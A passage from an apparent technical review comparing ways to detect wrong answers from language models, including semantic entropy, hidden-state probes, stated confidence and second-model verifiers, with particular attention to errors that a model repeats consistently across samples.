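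Two of the eight values for semantic entropy are slightly above 0.5 (0.52 and 0.54), so some of these errors must have had entropy above zero, possibly because Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples and the label from 15. If those were separate draws, an error could qualify for the label based on the 15 samples but vary across the ten.

The selection also affects token probability, though less directly, because an answer that 15 samples repeat will tend to have a high probability. But the selection does not force the AUROC down to 0.5, because token probability could still rank the errors as riskier if correct answers had even higher probabilities. On Llama, token probability keeps some of this ability, while on the two Qwen models its AUROC ranges from 0.46 to 0.55.

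The selection doesn't use P(True) or the probe, so their drops reflect properties of the signals themselves. Both do worse once the samples no longer disagree, so part of what they detect in ordinary errors must correlate with that disagreement. The rest is information that agreement among samples doesn't provide. The probe retains more of it than P(True) does, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 in every combination.

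This rules out the strictest version of the shared blind spot, at least for short factual questions. But it doesn't support full complementarity, because the probe does worse on self-consistent errors in all eight combinations. Cheang and colleagues' probes also stayed above chance on associated errors, but with lower scores.

The probe was trained only on self-consistent errors, an advantage that a deployed probe might not have, because a model's ordinary errors include both self-consistent and inconsistent ones. In mitigation tests by Simhi and colleagues, training on more confident errors helped, and the resulting probes did 1% to 5% better on those errors than existing general-purpose methods.

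### The temperature of the samples

Whether an error counts as self-consistent also depends on a sampling setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, samples follow the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model has to choose between two names and, at a temperature of 1, gives the wrong one a probability of 80%. At a temperature of 0.5, that probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong name is then about 40%, compared with 3.5% at a temperature of 1.

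So some of the errors in the self-consistent sets are probably of this milder kind, and semantic entropy might catch them if the samples were drawn at a temperature of 1. The errors it still missed would be the model's most confident ones. The probe's AUROC on those could be lower than 0.81, but we can't separate them from the milder errors using the published results.

### Repeated errors in larger models

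Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family and from 3 to 72 billion in the Qwen2.5 family. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply, but self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of all errors as models scale. If a small model makes 1,000 inconsistent errors and 500 self-consistent ones, a third of its errors are self-consistent. If a larger model makes 400 inconsistent errors and 500 self-consistent ones, the share is 56%. A check based on sampling agreement would miss a larger fraction of the larger model's errors, even though that model makes fewer errors overall.

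The count could stay constant even if the errors change. A larger model may correct some misconceptions but repeat a single wrong answer to questions where a smaller model guessed. Faulty reference answers could also help keep the count constant, since scaling won't correct them. The manual review suggests that the grader seldom made mistakes, but it may have missed mistakes in the datasets. The models are from 2024, so these counts don't establish whether the trend continues in current ones.

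### Questions that have no answer

The 500 unanswerable questions Chauhan took from SelfAware are a different source of repeated errors. Chauhan compared 15 scores for each model: six measures of sampling agreement, five scores based on token probabilities and four LLM judges.

On GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 had an AUROC below 0.5. The two exceptions, at 0.528 and 0.513, were judges from other companies. Only four of the 13 were clearly below 0.5, including P(True), which fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331. The 95% intervals for the others include 0.5, so they are better described as uninformative than as worse than chance.

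Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot of scores based on outputs. The grading makes the result harder to interpret. No answer to an unanswerable question can be right, so a response counts as correct if it declines to answer or expresses uncertainty, which a program checks by searching for phrases such as "I don't know". The test therefore measures whether a score gives refusals a lower risk than attempted answers.

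That is a different task from telling true answers from false ones. When a model replies "I don't know", P(True) is the probability it gives to that reply being a true answer, which could well be low. It might give an invented answer a higher probability. P(True) would then fall below chance but still help identify refusals. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.669. Searching for the same phrases as the grader would separate the two groups perfectly.

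Correct examples are also scarce. GPT-4o declined 9.4% of the questions (47 responses), and Llama-3-8B declined 7.2% (36). With so few correct responses, a handful of unusual ones can change the AUROC substantially.

### The same test on hidden states

Only Llama-3-8B gave Chauhan access to activations. A logistic probe on its last layer, trained to predict correctness on TriviaQA, had an AUROC of 0.72 on other TriviaQA questions and 0.44 on SelfAware (95% interval 0.35 to 0.52). The model's numbers had been compressed to four bits to save memory, so Chauhan repeated the test at 16-bit precision and on three earlier layers:

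| Layer (of 32) | Trained and tested on TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on SelfAware | Trained and tested on SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The choice of layer mattered more than the compression, which made little difference. All four layers do about equally well on TriviaQA, but the last scores slightly higher than the others, so a developer choosing by that score would pick the layer that does worst on SelfAware. After correcting for testing four layers, only layer 8 is distinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. Chauhan treats this as weak evidence that the blind spot doesn't extend to all of the model's activations, not as a usable detector.

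The right-hand column is only weak evidence against this. A probe trained on SelfAware itself finds no signal at any layer, but its training data included only 18 correct responses, far too few to find a reliable direction in this model's hidden states, which have 4,096 dimensions.

The meaning of "correct" also changes, from a true answer in training on TriviaQA to a refusal in testing on SelfAware. A refusal is not a true answer, and it often comes from a question on which the model has little information, so a probe that works as intended might well rate it as risky. The 0.44 is therefore weak evidence that activations lack a signal for invented answers. A better test would compare invented answers with correct answers to answerable questions, which SelfAware contains but Chauhan left out.

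### Errors caused by a misleading passage

Models can also repeat an error because the prompt contains it. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. Without context, it answered "Joe Biden", which matched its training data. When the prompt stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named him instead, and its chosen tokens had higher scores than they did without context.

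A larger test used another model to rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions so that they contained plausible falsehoods. Each of three models gave 15 answers per question. With the false passages, the share of correct answers was close to zero for many questions. On questions that a model answered mostly correctly without a passage and mostly incorrectly with a false one, its token-level uncertainty generally stayed low.

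Zhou and colleagues found that classifiers on hidden states consistently predicted correctness better than these uncertainty scores did. This suggests that activations contain extra information about errors of this kind too. However, all 15 samples for a question can be wrong without giving the same wrong answer, so the set is not limited to self-consistent errors.

### What the training label teaches a probe

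All the probes so far were trained on labels of correct and incorrect answers. Kossen and colleagues instead trained their semantic entropy probes to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. To make these labels, they drew ten samples per training question at a temperature of 1, then split the entropies into high and low groups at the cut-off that minimized the variation within the groups.

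Training a probe to predict semantic entropy pushes it to give ten samples of "Chicago" and ten samples of "Honolulu" the same low risk, even if the hidden states distinguish them, so it is trained to miss the same errors as semantic entropy. A probe trained on correctness gets opposite labels for the two and can use any difference that exists, so it misses these errors only where the hidden states of true and false answers are too similar.

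A semantic entropy probe, however, doesn't predict semantic entropy perfectly. Suppose questions about obscure people usually lead to high entropy, and the probe has learned to recognise such questions. It may then assign a high risk to one of them even when the samples agree. If the answer is wrong, the probe catches a self-consistent error only because it mispredicted the entropy. Such accidents could make it slightly better than semantic entropy at detecting these errors.

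These probes closely follow the model's certainty, as an experiment with supporting passages shows. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted risk also fell, although the probe had never been trained on prompts with passages. Predicted risk should fall when the passage is true, but we would expect it to fall too if a false passage made the samples agree on a wrong answer.

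A method's name may not match the labels used to train it. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, includes a "semantic entropy probe" that it trains on answers marked as correct or hallucinated. That makes it a correctness probe, so its scores can't show how a probe trained on entropy performs.

Correctness labels can be wrong. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked automatic labels against a person's on 100 answers from each of three datasets. On SciQ, labels from a common measure of word overlap matched the person's 55% of the time, and an LLM judge's labels matched 94% of the time. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC.

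Poor labels could especially hurt a probe's ability to detect confident errors. If word overlap marks correct but differently worded answers as wrong, the probe will learn to classify some facts the model firmly knows as errors, which is nearly the opposite of what it needs to learn.

### Performance on new questions

The choice of label also affects how well a probe carries over to new datasets. When Kossen and colleagues tested probes on the datasets they were trained on, the average difference in AUROC between the two labels was at most 0.03 in either direction. On a dataset left out of training, the semantic entropy probes did better with every model, by 0.02 to 0.11. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

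Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states may encode it more directly than they encode truth. A correctness probe may also learn features that predict accuracy only within its training data, such as which topics the model handles well.

Several other studies found that correctness probes transfer poorly between tasks. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained separate probes on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense, and tested each probe on the other two subjects. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applied a probe trained on mathematics problems to science questions from the ARC dataset. Srey and colleagues distinguished transfer to a related dataset, such as a second set of short factual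 questions, from transfer to a different task. The table also includes Tan and colleagues' averages, the only ones limited to self-consistent errors.

| AUROC of correctness probes | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a related dataset | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, self-consistent errors | 0.81 | 0.75 | not tested |
| Srey and colleagues, last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
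| Ha and Vo, Llama-2-7B | 0.72–0.78 | not tested | 0.52–0.67 |
| *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested on ARC | 0.63–0.69 | not tested | 0.54–0.55 |

(Srey and colleagues' first figure is an average over five models, and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B.)

SciQ and TriviaQA both consist of short factual questions, so Tan and colleagues tested only the easier kind of transfer. Moving to the other dataset still lowered the probe's average AUROC by 0.06 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.02 on inconsistent ones (from 0.91 to 0.89). If a change of task has a similarly unequal effect, a probe could lose most of its ability to detect repeated errors, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

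Some methods make probes transfer better, but they tend to make the probes more similar to the signals they are supposed to correct. One such method is to train the probe to predict semantic entropy. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input, and the one that transferred best to a different task, with an AUROC of 0.75, combines the entropy of the model's token probabilities with two measures of how much the hidden states vary between layers. Ha and Vo added token probabilities and entropies to the hidden states, which improved transfer in most cases but not all. A probe that relies more on token probabilities is likely to miss more of the wrong answers to which the model gives a high probability, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

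### How much a probe could catch

Tan and colleagues don't report how many errors the probes catch at a given threshold, but we can estimate it. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC determines the share of errors caught at any false alarm rate. When a probe wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, it catches 73% of errors if its AUROC is 0.91. It catches 48% at 0.81, the average for self-consistent errors on a familiar dataset, 37% at 0.75, and 18% at 0.60.

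If 10% of the answers on which all samples agree are wrong, a probe that catches 37% of these errors at this false alarm rate would lower the error rate among the returned answers to 7.2%. More samples might not achieve this reduction, but the probe would still miss most of the repeated errors.

A probe can miss more errors at a fixed threshold than its AUROC suggests. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports miss rates for probes that estimate, at the final step of a written solution, whether the solution is correct. At a threshold of 0.5, the probes missed between 47% and 82% of the wrong solutions, depending on the type of failure and the size of the model. The wrong solutions were not limited to errors that the model repeats, so such a restriction can't explain the miss rates.

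Probes do not always beat simpler signals. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared them with scores based on the confidence of the model's output. The output scores did better on all six models above 410 million parameters, by 0.087 in AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.157 on Pythia-6.9B. A probe could still do better on self-consistent errors, because output scores can do better overall by detecting guesses. A developer who compares detectors on all errors together might therefore discard the probe, even if it alone detects some of the repeated errors.

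### A test that could decide between the views

None of these experiments compares repeated errors with equally consistent correct answers. Tan and colleagues required consistency only for the errors, so the samples varied for some of the correct answers. A probe that responds to this variation would rate those correct answers as risky, which would lower its AUROC. Other differences between the errors and the correct answers, such as how well known their subjects are, could raise it.

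To settle this question, researchers could draw perhaps 100 samples per question at a temperature of 1 and keep only the questions on which all the samples agree, whether the answer is right or wrong. Semantic entropy would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. They would match the correct and wrong answers on token probability and on the popularity of the subject, and have people check the wrong ones against outside sources. They would then train one probe to predict correctness and another to predict semantic entropy, both on the same hidden states from other datasets and tasks, and report the share of errors each probe catches at a fixed false alarm rate.

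With 500 answers of each kind, the 95% interval for an AUROC near 0.7 would be about ±0.03, compared with about ±0.09 in Chauhan's test. If the correctness probe scored close to 0.5, the activations would be little help in detecting these errors, consistent with a shared blind spot. A score near the 0.89 that Tan and colleagues found for inconsistent errors on a related dataset would suggest instead that the signals complement each other.

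If the probe's score were intermediate, the researchers could test the third view by separating the errors where the model gives the right answer under some other prompt from those where it doesn't. If the probe detected the first group well and the second only at chance, the activations would reveal repeated errors mainly when the model has also learned the right answer.

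## Does stated confidence add independent information?

Stated confidence usually correlates only weakly with the other signals. It may add new information about which answers are wrong, or it may be mostly noise. We can't tell which from the correlation alone, because a random score would also have little or no correlation with the other signals.

Stated confidence does better than withholding answers at random only if, among the answers the other signals accept, it flags a larger share of the wrong ones than of the correct ones. Suppose the other signals accept 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Withholding a random 20% would remove, on average, 20 wrong answers and 180 correct ones. The joint miss rate would fall by a fifth, but 80 of the 800 remaining answers would be wrong, so the error rate would still be 10%.

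### Three signals on the same questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, a probe and sampling agreement in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fixed their hypotheses and pass rules in advance. Three of their six question sets were factual (SimpleQA, and PopQA questions about the most popular and the least popular subjects) and three were mathematical (GSM8K, and easier and harder MATH problems). They trained the probe to predict whether ten sampled answers would vary more than usual in meaning, so the training itself produces some of the agreement between the probe and sampling.

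Across all test questions, stated confidence and the probe had a correlation of 0.086. The correlation rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the scores separately for each model and question set, converting each score into the accuracy observed at that score. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty, since both calibrated signals are high on easy sets and low on hard ones, even if they carry little information within a set.

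The raw figure of 0.086 is no better as evidence that stated confidence adds independent information, because stated confidence is inconsistent across question formats. Ghosh and colleagues elicited it in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. They required a correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

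The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 87% of cases. In the choice format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds confident. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher.

Stated confidence is too unstable to correlate strongly with any other signal. Suppose it correlates at 0.13 with a rephrased version of itself, and a probe correlates at 0.6 with a retrained version of itself. By the formula for noisy measurements, stated confidence and the probe would correlate at only about √(0.13 × 0.6), or 0.28, even if they measured the same thing. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.086, so they probably do measure somewhat different things, but noise explains much of why the correlation is so far below 1.

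### Resolution

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones. They sorted the calibrated scores into ten bins and calculated

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) · (a_k − a)², summed over all bins k

where n_k is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number, a_k is the share of correct answers in the bin and a is the share overall. Resolution is zero if every bin has the same accuracy. Its maximum is a · (1 − a), which a signal reaches if every bin contains only correct or only wrong answers. The comparison used the 842 test questions for which all three signals were available. The models answered 28% of these correctly, so the maximum was 0.202.

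| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 16% |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 25% |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 31% |

Calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy across the bins. Stated confidence has the lowest error and the lowest resolution, and the two results are related. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a score that always equals the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about individual answers. Calibrated stated confidence was similar, staying near the average accuracy of each question set.

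Even the 0.032 may overstate how informative stated confidence is about individual answers, because the 842 questions come from ten combinations of model and question set. If two equally large sets had accuracies of 10% and 46%, a score that gave every question its set's accuracy would have a resolution of 0.18², or about 0.032, without distinguishing between questions within either set. Differences between sets can raise the other two figures in the same way, so the table is more reliable for ranking the signals than for measuring the gaps between them.

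The probe's figures also look less impressive next to those of a simple classifier that Ghosh and colleagues trained on weighted counts of the words in each question, with no access to the model. At the first layer where the probe became informative, it failed to beat the classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 factual ones. Probes at later layers beat it on all 11, but only after the researchers had picked the best of 21 layers on the same questions. A probe may therefore predict disagreement among samples partly from the kind of question that tends to cause it. If so, it would give little warning of a wrong answer to a question that looks easy.

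### Near-certainty about several different answers

Matta and colleagues found that a model's stated confidences can be inconsistent with each other. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, grouped them by meaning, and asked the model how likely each answer was to be correct. Only one group can be correct, so the confidences for the different groups should add up to 1. On average, the total was off by 5.1, which puts it at around 6. The model must often have given several incompatible answers to one question and rated each as nearly certain.

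If a model's sampled answers name Chicago, Honolulu, Nairobi and Los Angeles, the low agreement shows that the model is guessing, which the stated confidence in each answer would not show. On these questions, AUROC was 0.56 for stated confidence, 0.60 for P(True) and 0.83 for sampling agreement. Stated confidence can still be useful if it detects errors that every sample repeats, but Matta and colleagues did not test those separately.

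### When the model computes its confidence

Research on the mechanism suggests that a model starts to form its stated confidence before anyone asks for it, which counts against the concern that the rating is low in quality because the model makes up a number on request. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public weights, on TriviaQA questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's answer and then a request for a confidence rating. They found that the rating first takes shape at the line break directly after the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so at that point it has no information that a request for confidence will follow.

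Several interventions support this. Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" vector to the activations at the line break raised or lowered the rating, but the same change one token later had no effect. Copying the activations at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the high rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. The model produces its rating at the last token of the prompt. Blocking attention from that token to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking attention to the line break changed about 21%. The model seems to assess the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result, and retrieve it later.

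The stored assessment contains information beyond token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But the additional variation may not concern correctness. In the same experiments, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token log-probability.

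### Two readouts of one internal state

In a second study by the same group, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, first without and then with an option to abstain. They measured stated confidence and calibrated confidence, which is the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy. The two correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the other.

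To test whether confidence causes the decision to abstain, researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated questions with high calibrated confidence from those with low. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

They also trained probes on the activations just before the answer. These explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence, and mostly different parts of each. Neither measure added anything noticeable to what the activations already explained about the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are incomplete readouts of one richer internal state. (The first study found little sign of stated confidence before the answer, but its questions were open-ended. In a multiple-choice question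 the model has already seen the candidate answers.)

Two signals read from the same internal state could still correct each other's errors, since each could lose different information. But a probe trained on this state to predict correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as Gemma's calibrated confidence at 0.62. If the state contains little more information about correctness than token probability does, stated confidence can't add much.

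### Commitment and correctness

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran argues that much of the extra information in stated confidence concerns whether the model will stand by its answer. Four models without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models had no information about this choice when they rated their confidence.

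The most informative test removes what stated confidence has in common with token probability. Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from calibrated token probability, then kept only the difference between each rating and its predicted value. This difference predicted whether the model would commit to the answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64 over eight combinations of model and dataset. The median was 0.49 for predicting whether the answer was correct.

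Among answers with similar token probabilities, higher stated confidence made the model more likely to stand by its answer, but the answer was no more likely to be right. Token probability still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69 after Kumaran removed what it shared with stated confidence. When Kumaran used all the measures together to predict correctness, token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation, and the stated measures contributed a median of 2%.

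The same split appears in Gemma 4's activations. At the position after the answer, one probe predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. Kumaran then steered the model towards low confidence along the part of the stated-confidence direction that is independent of token probability. The model abstained more often, so this part affects behaviour.

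These results count strongly against the idea that stated confidence adds new information about correctness, but they have two limits. First, the AUROC of 0.49 covers all errors, and a signal at chance overall could still help on a small subset, such as the errors with the highest token probabilities. Second, the result doesn't carry over to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In the four that Kumaran tested, stated confidence also predicted commitment better than correctness, but it predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where both were available. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, its token probabilities are mostly near 1, because any doubt has appeared earlier in the working. Stated confidence can then contain information that the final token's probability no longer does.

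### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in 7-to-8-billion-parameter base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly across repeated samples, and another to predict the confidence it stated. In Qwen, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in correctness, and the second up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so their directions were nearly at right angles.

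This doesn't quite mean that the two outputs are unrelated. If w_A and w_B are the weights of two linear probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the outputs is

correlation = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A) × (w_B · Σ w_B)]

The correlation between activations along two directions equals the directions' cosine similarity only if the activations vary equally in all directions, which they don't. Miao and Ungar therefore also looked for the combinations of several accuracy directions and several confidence directions that correlated most strongly. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. After they removed ten confidence directions from the activations, a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. Information about accuracy and confidence therefore overlaps somewhat but is largely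 separate.

In this experiment, stated confidence is independent of the accuracy signal, but this independence is unhelpful because the accuracy signal is the one that predicts errors. The prompt also asks for confidence without having the model answer, so the rating can't reflect any particular wrong answer. The two signals matched even less well when a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. The similarity between the direction that separates high from low confidence and the one that separates high from low accuracy reached +0.26 with separate prompts and −0.63 with the joint prompt.

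Miao and Ungar then used steering to correct the ratings. Mistral's average stated confidence on MATH rose from 23% to 99% across the range of steering strengths they tried. They then set the strength for each question so that the stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's estimate, which cut Mistral's calibration error on MATH from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The corrected confidence is much better calibrated, but it repeats the probe's estimate. If the probe rates "Chicago" as likely to be correct, the steered model would also express high confidence in it, so a system that already uses the probe gains no second check.

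### Training the model to report its own consistency

Another way to improve stated confidence is to train the model on the results of repeated sampling. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B. Before fine-tuning, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of TriviaQA questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. For each training question, Cacioli sampled ten answers and set a target confidence based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer along with the target confidence.

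Cacioli's preregistered attempt to train a model to state its confidence failed. It used only training questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Nearly all the confidence targets were therefore 95%, so the model learned to state high confidence on every question, and its AUROC fell to 0.509. After seeing this, Cacioli put the other questions back, and the AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 of a score based on the entropy of the first token. A control trained with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. However, the model trained on the full set of questions stated either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The results with the full set come from one small model and one training run.

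Despite the title, the targets count samples that match the reference answer, not samples that agree with each other. A model that wrongly names Chicago in all ten samples would get a target of 5%, whereas a target based on agreement would be 95%. The trained confidence is therefore closer to a correctness probe with verbal output than to a semantic entropy probe. An actual probe on the original model's last layer reached 0.805 without any loss of accuracy.

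### Models that agree with their own mistakes

Stating confidence is one way a model checks its own work. For such a check to make sense, the model should apply the same concepts when judging an output as when producing it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this consistency in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In another, it produces an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid. Consistency varied a lot between models and tests, and the models' scores on the original benchmarks did not explain the variation.

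Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. They call this the consistency dilemma. A model that changes its standards between writing and checking is hard to use in an automated process, but one that applies the same standards may approve its own mistakes. For instance, a model that has learned a wrong dosage limit could use that limit both to write a prescription and to review it.

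The finding comes from comparing ten models, which can differ in many other ways that affect clinical mistakes. It also doesn't measure the miss rate of self-checking, which is the share of its own mistakes that a model approves. That rate could be high even in a model with low consistency overall.

### Where stated confidence does help

The best evidence that stated confidence adds independent information comes from reasoning models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROCs for stated confidence, sampling agreement and a combination of the two with different numbers of samples. On mathematics, the combination averaged 0.84 with the fewest samples and 0.88 with the most. Neither signal alone exceeded about 0.81, even with the most samples. Each signal therefore seems to contain information about correctness that the other lacks, because if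 the combination helped only by averaging out noise, more samples of a single signal should have brought a similar gain.

Machine translation offers a weaker example. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked two models how confident they were in individual words or tokens of a translation, without telling them that it was their own. These ratings had a correlation of at most 0.18 with token probability. A plausible explanation is that good synonyms lower one another's token probabilities, whereas a model that rates one word at a time can ignore the alternatives. Both signals found translation errors about equally well, and better than chance. But all the methods did poorly, with average F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, between 0.10 and 0.17. The researchers did not report results for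 combining the two signals.

Stated confidence may also do reasonably well on difficult science questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), it was the best of three signals for deciding which of GPT-4.1 mini's answers to withhold, while sampling agreement correlated most strongly with correctness. The test had only 50 questions, so either ranking could be due to chance.

For models that answer without reasoning, noise and commitment explain the weak correlations better than independent information does. For reasoning models, the gain from combining signals suggests that stated confidence does add independent information. For both kinds of model, an extra check is most valuable on errors that the other signals miss, but these experiments include no separate results for stated confidence on those errors. The closest figure is for P(True), which had an average AUROC of 0.66 on self-consistent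 errors. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for probes, a signal like this catches about 24% of such errors when it wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. It would lower the error rate among the 1,000 accepted answers in the coin example from 10% to 8.6%. A probe with an AUROC of 0.81 would lower it to 6.0% at the same false-alarm rate.

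## Does a second model miss different errors?

If one model has wrongly learned that Obama was born in Chicago, a second model may still answer "Honolulu". A system can check for such errors by comparing the two models' answers, asking the second model for a verdict on the first one's answer, or probing the second model's activations while it reads that answer. All three methods fail if both models have learned the same false association.

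### Adding a probe on another model

Tan and colleagues gave a question and the first model's answer to a second model, which they call the verifier. They trained a probe on the verifier's hidden states to predict whether the answer was wrong, then mixed its score with that of a probe on the first model:

combined risk = (1 − λ) · first model's probe + λ · verifier's probe

The mixture uses only the first model at λ = 0 and only the verifier at λ = 1. Tan and colleagues chose λ using separate validation questions. The verifier processes the answer only once, so this method takes much less compute than sampling several answers from a second model.

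Tan and colleagues expected a second model to help because models seldom repeat each other's self-consistent errors. In an earlier version of their paper, Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5-14B. The published version compares Qwen2.5-7B with five other models, which repeated 5% to 14% of its self-consistent errors on TriviaQA and 13% to 29% on SciQ. However, an error counts as repeated only if the second model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. A model that gives that answer in 14 of them doesn't count, even though it has much the same misconception.

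The second model helped most where a single model's probe was weakest. Averaged over four models and two datasets, the mixture raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on the other dataset. The gains on inconsistent errors were smaller, at 0.03 and 0.04. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, a system that wrongly flags 10% of correct answers would catch 61% of self-consistent errors instead of 48% on the dataset its probes were trained on, and 52% instead of 37% on a new one.

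### Different knowledge or more knowledge

A verifier can help because its misconceptions differ from the first model's or because it simply knows more. Most of the verifiers in the main test were larger than the models they checked, so those results don't separate the two. A smaller test by Tan and colleagues comes closer. They checked Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, where its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825:

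| Verifier | Share of the errors it repeats | Verifier's probe alone | Best mixture | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13% | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22% | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

Used alone, the 3B verifiers do slightly worse than the original probe, and they help only as part of a mixture. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best mixture gives the original model's probe no weight, so the whole gain comes from replacing a weaker probe with a stronger one. The result is nearly the same with Llama-3.1-70B, where mixing adds only 0.005 to what its probe achieves alone.

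The verifier's size matters more here than its model family. Moving from a 3B verifier to one of about 70B adds 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on TriviaQA, while switching from Qwen to Llama at a similar size adds about 0.01 on each. A low overlap in errors also doesn't predict a large gain. On SciQ, Qwen2.5-3B repeats the fewest of the 7B model's errors but helps least, while Qwen2.5-72B repeats the most but helps a lot. A small model may repeat few confident errors because it is rarely consistent when it is wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B made 2,303 self-consistent errors and 31,076 inconsistent ones.

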